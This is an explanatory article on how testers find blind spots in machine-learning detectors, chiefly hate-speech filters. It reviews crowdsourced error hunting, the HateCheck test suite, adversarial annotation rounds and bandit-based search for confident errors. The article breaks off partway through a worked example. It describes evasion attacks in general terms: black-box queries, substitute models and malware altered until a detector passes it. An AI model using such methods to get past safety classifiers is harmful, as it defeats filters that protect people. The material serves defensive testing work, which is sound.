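# Finding the blind spots of machine-learning detectors before and after release

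## What is a blind spot, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A detector is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Examples include malware scanners, phishing filters, hate-speech classifiers and the classifiers that screen a chatbot's traffic. To build one, developers collect examples, label each one correctly, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The trained model is then used on unlabeled inputs, and it sorts some of them wrongly. A blind spot is a group of related inputs that a detector gets wrong for the same reason.

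SecurityWeek's *Bot vs Bot in Never-Ending Cycle of Improving Artificial intelligence* reports that Hyrum Anderson, then technical director of data science at the security firm Endgame, told the Black Hat security conference that all machine-learning models have blind spots. Few people in the field would disagree, but blind spots are hard to find, and the usual way of testing a model is poorly suited to finding them.

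### The score, the threshold and the base rate

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that built a filter for hateful web pages to protect advertisers, whose ads sometimes appear beside racist or antisemitic material. The model gives each page a "hate score". Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the firm flags every page that scores above a threshold of 0.5.

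The filter can then make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is a hateful page that scores below the threshold and goes through as harmless. A false alarm (false positive) is a harmless page that scores above it and gets flagged. If the firm lowers the threshold, the filter catches more hateful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Attenberg and colleagues treat the miss as the more serious error because a single advertisement on a hateful page can damage a company's public image.

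How often a tester comes across a miss depends on the base rate, the share of harmful inputs in the traffic that the detector sees. Attenberg and colleagues put hateful pages at less than 0.1% of the web. Let the share be exactly 0.1%, and let the filter be right on 95% of hateful pages and on 95% of harmless ones. A tester draws 20,000 pages at random and has people label them all. The expected result looks like this:

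| | Filter flags the page | Filter passes the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless pages | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

So the tester pays for 20,000 labels and gets one miss, amid about 1,000 false alarms. (The paper prints "95% error rate" for this filter, but its figures require 95% accuracy. A filter that was wrong on 95% of hateful pages would produce 19 misses in the same sample.) In general the expected number of random inputs per miss is

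1 / (base rate × miss rate) = 1 / (0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000.

If hateful pages make up only 0.01% of the traffic, the tester needs 200,000 labels to find one miss on average. Labels from a single person are often unreliable, as Attenberg and colleagues point out, so each page may need two or three judgements. Even when one miss is expected in a sample of 20,000, there is about a 37% chance that the sample contains none. Checking only the pages that the filter passed saves little work, because it passed 18,982 of the 20,000.

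One miss in 20,000 pages may sound tolerable. A filter that handles a billion pages at this rate lets through 50,000 hateful ones.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. A filter that passed every page on the web would be right 99.9% of the time but would catch no hateful pages. Accuracy on the hateful pages alone is a better measure, but it is still an average. A filter with a 95% detection rate might miss one hateful page in twenty more or less at random, or it might miss every page of one particular kind that makes up 5% of the hateful pages and catch all the rest. In the second case the filter has a blind spot, and anyone who learns of it can get that kind of page through every time.

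Test data often share the gaps of training data. Developers usually test on a held-back part of their labelled collection, so a kind of page missing from the collection is also missing from the test. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, define "weak spots" as classes of examples that a model cannot judge accurately and that the evaluation set lacks. They add that many evaluation sets consist largely of easy items, such as photographs with an obvious subject, and leave out the ambiguous cases that arise in use.

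Running the filter and waiting for complaints does not make up for this. A bank that misses a fraudulent card payment will eventually hear from the cardholder, but Attenberg and colleagues observe that a firm usually never learns that its filter has passed a hateful page as harmless.

### Uncertain errors and confident errors

Misses differ in how far they fall from the threshold. A hateful page with a score of 0.45 is a near miss that a slightly lower threshold would have caught. A threshold low enough to catch a hateful page with a score of 0.01 would also flag a large part of the harmless web. "Confidence" here means only that the score is far from the threshold.

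Attenberg and colleagues take their names for the two kinds of error from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Known unknowns are errors that the model makes with low confidence, and unknown unknowns are errors that it makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines unknown unknowns in a way that a program can apply. The system's designer chooses a confidence cut-off τ and a critical class *c*, the label that does harm when the model gives it wrongly. An input *x* is an unknown unknown if the model labels it *c* with confidence above τ and its true label is something else. For the hate filter, *c* is "harmless". A miss that counts as an unknown unknown at τ = 0.7 may not count at τ = 0.9, so tallies from different studies are comparable only where the cut-offs match.

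The standard remedy for scarce labels is active learning, a family of methods that pick out the most informative inputs and ask people to label only those. Some methods take the inputs whose scores lie nearest the threshold, while others train several models and take the inputs on which they disagree. As Attenberg and colleagues note, most of them use the labels where the model is least certain. Suppose the firm has the budget for 1,000 labels and uses them on the 1,000 pages with scores closest to 0.5. It will find many errors, and these borderline pages are useful for improving the model. But the hateful page at 0.01 will not be among them, or among the next 1,000, because the method selects pages by their scores and this page's score is wrong. In Aroyo and Paritosh's example, a person checks a photograph only if the system is unsure whether it shows a cat.

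As a compromise, quality-control teams often divide the range of scores into equal bands and draw the same number of pages from each. Since most pages score near 0, this takes relatively more pages from the middle of the range than a random sample would, and finds more errors per label. Most of these are again near misses. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a team could find still more errors per label by sampling only the uncertain band, but every error it found would then be a known unknown. The number of errors per label is therefore a misleading measure of a test's worth. Drawing at random from the confident band has the opposite problem, because the base rate of errors there is so low. With a capable model in service, they write, it may take millions of samples to find one confident error.

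### Where blind spots come from

Many blind spots come from cases missing from the training data. Hate speech is rare, and some kinds are far rarer than others. Attenberg and colleagues mention two real examples, hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners. Because such pages are rare, they are easy to overlook when building a filter and hard to find when testing it.

A model may also rely on an incidental feature, one that matches the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of cats and dogs, trained on pictures in which the dogs are black and the cats are white or brown. The model could use whiskers and nose shape to tell the animals apart, but because colour separates them perfectly in these pictures, it may use colour alone. It will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The lack of white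 dogs in the training set makes this reliance possible, since with a few of them colour would no longer have separated the animals perfectly. A hate filter could fail in the same way if most of its hateful training pages came from a handful of forums and the model came to depend on how those forums look.

People who want to get past a detector also look for inputs that it lets through, or make them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard terms for this. An evasion attack changes an input so that a model already in service misclassifies it, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could construct such inputs for the simple linear models then used as spam filters. Around 2013, two groups independently found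 efficient ways to do this for neural networks.

Evasion happens outside the laboratory too, although the evidence is patchy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and others of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent the inputs it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these inputs, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple image edits, without mathematical optimisation. The researchers could not count the manipulated pages that the detector confidently judged legitimate, because those pages never reached the analysts.

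Drift is a change over time in the inputs that a released detector receives. A hate-speech filter that was accurate at release becomes less accurate, though the filter itself is unchanged, when new slurs come into use or a group that attracted little hatred last year attracts much more this year. Lakkaraju and colleagues list differences in time and place between training and use among the sources of unknown unknowns, along with subtle shifts in the task itself, as when a firm widens its definition of hate speech. NIST calls data "out-of-distribution" if it was collected at a different time or under different conditions from the training data. Developers can watch for drift only once the detector is in use.

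These causes overlap. A new slur is a case of drift and is also absent from the training data, and a person who manipulates pages will do best by exploiting an incidental feature. The errors from all these causes tend to cluster, as when all the white dogs are misclassified for the same reason. Lakkaraju and colleagues build their search method on the assumption that unknown unknowns gather in particular regions of the data, and Attenberg and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment in which they paid people to find pages the filter got wrong. Where the assumption holds, one confident error is a clue to others. It will not hold for every error, because some pages are ambiguous and a miss among them may not lead to any others.

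### What a probe needs

Probing means feeding a trained detector chosen inputs to find its errors. A tester needs inputs to try, a way to find the correct answer for each, a rule for deciding which altered inputs count, and some access to the detector.

Candidate inputs can come from ordinary traffic, large existing collections, people who invent or remember awkward cases, or programs that alter known harmful inputs step by step. Random traffic is the poorest of these sources because harmful inputs are rare in it.

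The oracle is whatever supplies the true label. For hateful pages, it is normally a panel of human judges. For malware, it may be a sandbox, an isolated machine on which testers run a suspect file and watch what it does. Sometimes it is an incident report that arrives months later. Lakkaraju and colleagues define the oracle as a function that takes an input and returns its true label and the cost of obtaining that label, and they give the tester a fixed budget of questions to the oracle. That budget is separate from the number of queries, which are inputs submitted to the detector. A tester can often send a detector thousands of inputs for very little money, while every question to a human judge takes time and adds to the wage bill.

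An oracle can also be wrong or have no clear answer. Attenberg and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute the truth about a page once it was known. But people do dispute what counts as hate speech, so some apparent misses will be disagreements among the judges.

When a tester alters an input, the result is a valid test only if it still does or means what the original did. If someone edits a hateful page until the filter passes it, and the edited page is no longer hateful, the filter has made no mistake. With photographs, researchers usually ensure validity by keeping the change too small for a person to notice. This does not work for text or software, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a trivial edit can stop a program from running. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network-security detectors, both of which found that methods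 designed for images could not be applied directly because they produced inputs that could not exist in practice. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as any modified input that causes a misclassification, without requiring that the input still be harmful. Readers can therefore conclude little from a reported evasion rate unless they know how the researchers checked validity.

Access comes in three levels.

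| Access | What the tester sees | Term in Vassilev and colleagues | How a search can proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights, meaning the numbers that training has set | White-box attack | Calculate which small change to the input lowers the score fastest, make it, and repeat |
| Score-only | The score of each input submitted | Score-based black-box attack | Submit slightly different inputs and infer from their scores which direction is promising |
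| Label-only | The verdict alone, harmful or harmless | Decision-based black-box attack | Find a point where the verdict flips and explore along that boundary |

The firm that built the hate filter has white-box access to it. A contractor whom the firm allows to see the scores has score-only access. A website owner who can see only whether advertisements appear on a page has label-only access, and gets one bit of information per query. NIST's definition of white-box is stricter than the one in the table because it includes knowledge of the training data. Under that definition, a tester who has the weights but not the data would count as "gray-box", a category for everything between white-box and black-box.

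Having less access to a detector slows the search for blind spots but doesn't prevent it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, because examples made for one model often fool another. The main reason for a developer to test with white-box access is that it approximates the worst case, in which the detector can't rely on its scores staying secret.

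### From computer security to trained models

The practice of attacking one's own defences is much older than machine learning. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners kept red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems, and in the following decade organisations hired outside specialists, often called "tiger teams", to do similar work. In computer security, NIST defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", as quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025).

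Researchers applied the practice to trained models during the 2010s. Attenberg and colleagues compared their paid workers to the "white hat" hackers whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Anderson's talk at Black Hat described a program that automatically altered malware until a detector no longer flagged it, so that defenders could fix the weakness before anyone else found it. Microsoft founded an AI Red Team in 2018 to probe AI systems for failures.

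The term "red teaming" has since widened. The NIST taxonomy defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often but not necessarily by adversarial methods. This definition suits detectors because manipulation is only one cause of their blind spots. A tester who thinks of trying a white dog is doing useful work without imitating an enemy. Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming has lost part of its original purpose, which they say was to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, because most AI red teams now test a finished model. A team of the older kind might have asked the firm whether scoring single pages was a sensible way to protect advertisers.

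Software vulnerabilities and weaknesses in AI models also differ in how easily they can be repaired. A typical software vulnerability is a specific mistake, such as a badly configured access control, that a programmer can often fix with a small change to the code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that many weaknesses of AI models have no known repair of that sort. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress on robustness, and it is often hard to say why a model fails. Some conventional flaws also lack a general fix. The paper's example is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that the industry manages by blocking particular exploits and making attacks harder. The paper recommends handling weaknesses in AI models similarly, recording each weakness as a class and each working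 attack as an instance of it. For a detector, the blind spot is the class and the page it missed is an instance, so a firm that blocks the page has not yet dealt with the blind spot.

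## How do people find a detector's errors by hand?

People who know what hate speech looks like can search for pages that a filter is likely to get wrong, instead of waiting for hateful pages to turn up in a random sample. Researchers have organised this search by paying members of the public for each error they find, by writing fixed sets of test cases for suspected weaknesses, and by hiring a team to attack a detector repeatedly while its developers retrain it. The best-documented example of each method comes from hate speech detection. The first dates from 2011 and the others from 2020 and 2021, and the detectors tested were much weaker than the best of 2026. The methods remain more useful than the results, though studies from 2025 and 2026 have reused the test sets or found the same weaknesses in newer systems.

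### Paying for errors: Beat the Machine

In the experiment that gave *Beat the Machine* its name, Attenberg and colleagues went through four designs.

In the first, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted the addresses of web pages they expected the filter to misclassify. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the filter got wrong. A separate group of trusted people judged the pages, and the system compared their judgements with the filter's output. This took from a few minutes to a few hours, and meanwhile the workers could not tell whether they were looking in the right places.

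The second design ran the filter on each page immediately, showed the worker the verdict and asked whether it was correct. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once the judges confirmed the error. This removed most of the delay, but Attenberg and colleagues wanted misses and received mostly false alarms, which paid the same and were much easier to find because the base rate was so low. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and disputing every verdict.

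The third design split the job into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for hateful pages that the filter passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. Workers found this easier to understand, and the system could immediately reject useless submissions, such as a page sent to the first task that the filter had clearly flagged. But workers still earned the same bonus for a near miss as for a confident error, so they had no reason to look for confident errors.

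In the fourth design, the bonus rose with the filter's confidence in its wrong verdict. Workers earned 1,000 points, worth 50 cents, for an error the filter made with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one made with 75% confidence. They could also earn a little for a page that the filter got right but was unsure about.

Attenberg and colleagues tried this last design on a hate speech filter and an adult content filter. They compared it with the usual quality check, in which students inspected equal numbers of pages from each band of scores.

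| | Errors among pages the students inspected | Errors among pages the workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

A quarter of the errors the workers found were objectionable pages that the filter had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors the students found were near misses. If that share holds for the hate filter alone, about seven of every 100 submissions were fully confident misses. Those 100 submissions cost at most $13.70 in base pay and error bonuses, excluding the judges' wages. By comparison, random checking took about 20,000 labels per miss in the earlier calculation.

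The percentages in the two columns measure slightly different things, though. The students' figure counts every page they inspected. The workers saw the filter's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could drop the pages it got right, and the 27% leaves out those pages and the time spent on them. Attenberg and colleagues report neither the number of dropped pages nor the time spent on them, so it is unclear from their comparison which method finds more errors per hour or per dollar. Oddly, 73% of the hate-speech submissions were not errors, even though the workers had seen the verdicts. The base pay, disagreements with the judges and the small bonus for uncertain verdicts may each explain some of this. The 27% also does not measure how often the filter fails in ordinary traffic, because the workers went looking for failures.

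Attenberg and colleagues also wanted to know whether the workers had found isolated odd pages or whole areas that the filter got wrong. They trained a new model on the workers' pages to tell misses from false alarms, then tested it on pages of the same kind that they had held back. The model did well, which it could not have done if every page had been an oddity. A second model, trained and tested the same way on pages from the students' sample, did less well, as expected with borderline cases. Each model did poorly on the other's pages.

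So the two methods had found different kinds of error, and the errors the workers found had features in common, as they would if the filter had systematic gaps. But the workers may have created part of this pattern by how they searched. If a worker finds a hateful forum that the filter passes and submits twenty pages from it, the collection becomes more coherent. The test cannot distinguish this effect from a weakness of the filter, and it does not measure how many blind spots the workers missed.

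Google's CATS4ML challenge ("Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning"), which was open until April 2021, applied the idea to photographs. Aroyo and Paritosh invited people to search Open Images, a large public collection, for pictures that models confidently mislabel. Participants submitted an unaltered image with one of 24 chosen labels, and they scored if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave that label. The same image could count as a false alarm under one label and a miss under another. Averaging favors mistakes that the models share, so an image that only one model misreads may earn nothing.

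Restricting the search to an existing collection also made it practical. Anyone can write a sentence to test a text filter, but *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) argues that it is unrealistic to ask workers to produce images on which a model fails, and that even searching the web for them is hard on a large scale. However, participants who search a collection can find only the failures it contains.

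### Turning a suspicion into a test: HateCheck

Workers paid per error can search wherever they like, and the pages they find are failures of one particular filter. A developer who wants to compare several detectors, or two versions of the same one, needs a fixed set of inputs. Software engineers have long used functional tests for this purpose. They specify what a program should do with certain inputs, run it, and check the outputs without looking at the code. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of functional tests for English hate-speech detectors. A tester can use it with label-only access to the detector.

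Röttger and colleagues started with a list of 59 suspected weaknesses, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that monitor online hate or support its victims. One interviewee described a moderation system flagging people's quotations of hateful remarks when they were calling out the person who made them. The researchers then cut the list to 29 by removing weaknesses that involved images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as whether a joke is hateful.

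For each of the 29 tests, they wrote a group of short texts with the same correct label. They turned the complaint about quotations into two tests, one with 173 texts that quote a hateful statement to condemn it, and one with 141 that condemn such a statement without quoting it. Most of the texts came from templates, which are sentences with a blank that a program fills with the name of each of seven groups, such as "women", "Muslims" and "disabled people". Eighteen of the tests use hateful texts, and the other eleven use harmless texts that look like hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". A detector that flags every mention of immigrants will pass the tests that use hateful texts about them but fail the tests that use harmless ones.

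Finally, Röttger and colleagues checked the labels by having five trained annotators judge every text. In 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed those texts and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 texts averaging about nine words each.

They ran the tests in December 2020 and January 2021 on four detectors. Two were commercial products, Perspective (from Jigsaw, a Google company) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat). They made the other two by training BERT, a widely used language model, each on a different collection of tweets. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on some of the tests.

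| Test | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87 | 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Implicit insults | Hateful | 71 | 61 | 85 | 0 |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Reclaimed slurs (used by the group they once insulted) | Harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
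| Condemnation that quotes hate | Harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| All 3,728 texts | | 63 | 60 | 77 | 33 |

The bottom row is the least useful because hateful texts make up 69% of the suite, so a program that flagged everything would score higher than three of the four detectors. A developer can learn more from the individual tests. Perspective and the BERT detectors handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly, but they flagged most texts that contained a hateful phrase, even when the writer was rejecting it. They seem to have relied on the phrase as an incidental feature. SiftNinja had the opposite fault and failed to flag 91% of the hateful texts.

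The suite also revealed a difference between the two BERT detectors that ordinary testing had missed. Their scores were almost identical on held-back tweets from their own collections. On the template texts, the first correctly classified 35% of those that mentioned women and 69% to 74% of those that mentioned any other group. The second correctly classified only 37% of those that mentioned disabled people. Because the two detectors have the same design, Röttger and colleagues take the contrast as a sign of how much the training data matter.

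These tests can reveal a detector's weaknesses, but passing one shows only that the detector handles one kind of sentence. Röttger and colleagues say the same of their suite and describe it as an addition to testing on real posts. Its texts are short and vary one feature at a time, and its fixed list cannot include slurs that came into use later. The suite is also hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

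Several of the weaknesses found in the detectors of 2020 also appear in later models. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave three general language models the HateCheck texts along with various definitions of hate speech. When a text quoted hate speech to condemn it, Llama-3 was wrong in 94% of cases, Flan-T5 in 85% and Mistral in 77%.

Commercial products had similar trouble. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five moderation services during 2024, using four other collections of texts. All five services wrongly flagged condemnations of hate and reclaimed slurs. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, without slurs or group names, a kind of hate that HateCheck's templates barely cover. On a partly machine-written collection of such texts, Perspective missed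 75% of the hateful ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught some of the hate it missed, since Perspective gave a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time.

By October 2026 the best models were scoring close to the maximum on HateCheck. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, report results as macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the hateful and the harmless class and reaches 1 when every verdict is right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck. On a collection of ordinary comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter it scored 0.682, well behind Decider, a much smaller model that scored 0.801 there but 0.730 on HateCheck. GPT-6 Sol's low score on the comments may partly reflect the different definition of hateful used by the people who labelled them. Its high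 score on HateCheck should also be read with caution, because the suite has been public for years and, as Paschalides and colleagues warn, the models may have seen it in training. Whatever the reasons for the scores, a developer could not have used HateCheck to predict which of these two models would do better on the comments.

### Attacking in rounds: Learning from the Worst

People who attack a live detector can adapt when it changes, which a fixed test suite cannot do. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) employed 20 annotators over four months to write texts that a hate-speech detector would get wrong. The annotators worked in four rounds of about 10,000 texts each. After each round, the researchers retrained the detector on the annotators' texts, and the annotators then attacked the new version.

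The first version of the detector was a language model trained on 11 public collections with 468,928 texts. In round 1, the annotators typed in whatever they could think of and saw the detector's verdict at once. For round 2, the researchers gave them a list of 22 known weak points to aim at. From round 2 on, half of the texts were minimal edits, in which an annotator changed an existing text just enough to reverse its correct label, for example by redirecting an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The annotators made these edits without seeing the verdicts. In rounds 3 and 4, they took their ideas from real hateful material online, and in round 4 each annotator focused on one target group and studied the forums where people attack it.

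| Round | Errors, all texts | Misses, as share of hateful texts | False alarms, as share of harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's running text swaps the last two columns for rounds 1 and 4. The number of texts of each kind in round 1 fits the order given here.)

The overall error rate halved, but all of the improvement after round 2 came from fewer false alarms. The annotators got hateful texts past the detector slightly more often in round 4 than in round 2. These rates depend on the annotators as well as the detector, and Vidgen and colleagues believe they understate the detector's progress, because the annotators became more skilled and the texts became harder. Some kinds of hate remained much harder to detect than others. Over rounds 2 to 4, the detector missed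 about 18% of threats, but 46% of subtle hostility and 55% of texts that praised hateful people, groups or events.

Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck, a fixed set of texts, to compare versions of their detector across rounds. The first version got 60% of the texts right and the fourth got 95%. But when annotators attacked the fourth version in round 4, it was wrong about 27.7% of their texts. A developer who had looked only at HateCheck would have thought the detector nearly finished. The 95% may also slightly overstate the detector's accuracy, because the weak points that annotators targeted in round 2 resemble those that HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 texts that were the same in HateCheck and the annotators' collection apart from capitals and punctuation.

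Round 2 also revealed a problem with templates. Once an annotator had found a sentence that the detector got wrong, she could resubmit it with a different group named each time. This raised her count of errors and covered more groups, but the retrained model quickly learned the pattern and gained little else from the extra copies. Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. Templates suit HateCheck because it is meant for measurement, and sentences that differ only in the group named allow a fair comparison between groups.

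Researchers still use the collection. Paschalides and colleagues trained a small language model on it, which then scored 0.845 on HateCheck. Trained instead on either of two collections of ordinary posts, the same model scored at most 0.334. The comparison favours the annotators' texts because, like HateCheck's, they were written to probe detectors. Even GPT-6 Sol scored lower on the annotators' texts (0.897) than on HateCheck, although the annotators wrote them to get past a model from 2020.

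Language models now write hate speech too. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts written by language models, and they recommend that developers keep updating their detectors with such texts.

### What manual work needs

The knowledge people need to find errors depends on the detector. Most of the people Röttger and colleagues interviewed had no technical background, but they had dealt with online hate for years, and most had been targets themselves. Untrained workers were good enough for *Beat the Machine*, since almost anyone can recognise a crudely racist web page. Vidgen and colleagues trained their annotators at length, because finding and imitating less obvious kinds of hate takes experience. Few members of the public could alter malware without breaking it.

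However, small expert teams have their own habits. In round 2, the detector did well on test texts by the annotators who had written its training texts, but substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work Vidgen and colleagues had kept out of training. From then on, about half of each test set came from people who had written none of the training texts.

Testers also need quick feedback, as the first *Beat the Machine* design showed. From a verdict alone, they can learn whether an attempt worked but not where to try next. Vandenhof's *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a way to guide them. A program derives simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident verdicts, and workers then look for an example that fits a rule but that the model gets wrong. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the rule might be "white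 animals are cats", and a worker who read it would quickly think of a white dog.

People who are paid per error look for the easiest errors that qualify, which is why the second *Beat the Machine* design filled up with false alarms. The final design paid more for confident errors, but it still paid as much for the twentieth page from one hateful forum as for the first. To find many different blind spots, a firm would have to pay less for repeats and decide what counts as a repeat. Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour instead, about 50% above the local living wage. This removed the reason to cheat, though the annotators' use of templates suggests that they still cared about their error counts.

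Someone other than the finder has to decide whether an error is real. Attenberg and colleagues recruited their judges separately from their workers. In round 2 of *Learning from the Worst*, three to five other annotators checked each original text that the detector had apparently misclassified, and experts settled the disputes. Judging became harder as the attacks improved. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about the original texts fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, as a larger share of the hateful material became subtle. Reasonable people would therefore label some of the late "misses" differently. HateCheck's annotators reached 0.93 on a similar scale, but Röttger and colleagues had already dropped the topics on which people disagree, so a developer cannot use their suite to learn how a detector handles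 hateful jokes.

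## How are groups of confident errors found in data that already exists?

Paid workers and annotators search for pages that a filter gets wrong, or write them. But a firm that has run its hate filter for some months already has millions of scored pages, including some confident misses. People have labelled almost none of the pages. The firm can pay for a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so it has to choose which pages to label.

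Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this choice into a mathematical problem. The pool consists of the *N* pages that the filter passed as harmless with confidence above the cut-off τ. The tester may put *B* questions to the oracle, one at a time, and each answer earns a utility:

- 1 − γ × cost, if the page turns out to be hateful
- −γ × cost, if the filter was right

The cost lies between 0 and 1 and can be higher for longer pages. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ, the weight given to cost, at 0.2. The tester aims to pick the *B* pages with the largest total utility, and needs score-only access and some features of each page, such as its words.

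### Sorting the pool and following the errors

Their method has two steps. In the first, a program sorts the pool into groups using short descriptions that each fit many pages, such as "contains this word but not that one". It picks descriptions until every page belongs to a group. It gives priority to short descriptions whose pages have similar features and scores and differ from the pages in other groups, because a filter probably scores such pages by the same logic. Finding the best set of descriptions would take far too long, so the program picks one at a time, which gives a result within a factor of about ln *N* of the best.

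The second step decides which group to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Here each group is a machine and each label is a play. The program labels one random page from every group, and from then on it samples the group with the highest value of

average utility so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

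where *t* is the number of labels spent in total and *n* the number spent on that group. The second term is large for groups with few labels, so the program returns now and then to a group that started badly. Labelled pages leave the pool, so a group rich in errors becomes poorer as the search goes on. The program therefore gives an old result less weight, in proportion to how far the group has shrunk since.

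Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on two collections of sentences about films, on Amazon reviews, and on pictures of cats and dogs. They created the blind spots themselves through their choice of training data. They removed some kinds of sentences from the film training data, and they trained the review model on electronics but tested it on books. As in the earlier example, they trained the picture model only on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The cut-off τ was 0.65, and the budget was 20% of the pool.

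The grouping concentrated the confident errors, as intended. Their entropy across the groups, which is lower when a few groups hold most of the errors, was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. Grouping by both features and scores worked much better than grouping by either alone. The bandit formula beat other bandit formulas on three of the four collections, and the full method beat both random sampling and labelling the least certain items in the pool. On the pictures, it sampled heavily from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly avoided the white cats, which the model had seen in training.

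These conditions favoured the method, which assumes that errors cluster, as they are likely to when researchers delete a whole kind of example from the training data. Positive reviews and dogs are also far more common than hateful pages. With the earlier base rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, a million pages drawn at random from a firm's traffic contain about 50 misses. If the program puts 40 of these into one group of 1,000 pages, the bandit needs about 25 labels in that group to find the first. But with a thousand groups of that size, the opening round of one label per group uses 1,000 labels and will probably find nothing. If the misses are scattered over many groups, the bandit has nothing to guide its search.

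### Many copies of one error

A bandit that finds a group with many errors keeps sampling from it. Bansal and Weld (2018) object in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that the tester may then keep rediscovering the same blind spot. When they ran an ideal version of the bandit on pictures of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors it found were tabby cats near a cage. Under the utility above, the fifth such cat counts as much as the first example of a new blind spot, and a freak error counts as much as one in a common kind of picture.

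Their alternative values a set of errors by how much of the pool it helps to explain. For every item *x* in the pool, the program finds the most similar confident error found so far, and then adds up

confidence in *x* × similarity of *x* to that error

over the whole pool. Similarity is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they grow less alike. A near-copy of a known error adds almost nothing to the sum, while an error in a crowded and unexplored part of the pool adds a lot.

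To choose the next item, the program estimates the chance that each unlabelled item is an error, multiplies it by the coverage that the item would add, and picks the item with the highest product. It starts from the model's confidence and revises the estimate for a whole cluster of similar items after each label. This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best next step without planning further ahead. A greedy search that has all the true labels in advance is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, because each new error adds less coverage the more errors the tester already has. A real search can use any number of labels on verdicts that turn out to be correct, and Bansal and Weld give no lower limit for its coverage. On versions of the same four collections, their search reached between 48% and 74% of the coverage of the fully informed search. It scored 24% to 46%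 higher than the bandit, though on a measure that the bandit was not built to maximise.

To compare the rules, suppose the pool has three groups of 1,000 pages each. Confident misses make up 60% of group A, 20% of group B and 5% of group C, and the firm can afford 30 labels of equal cost.

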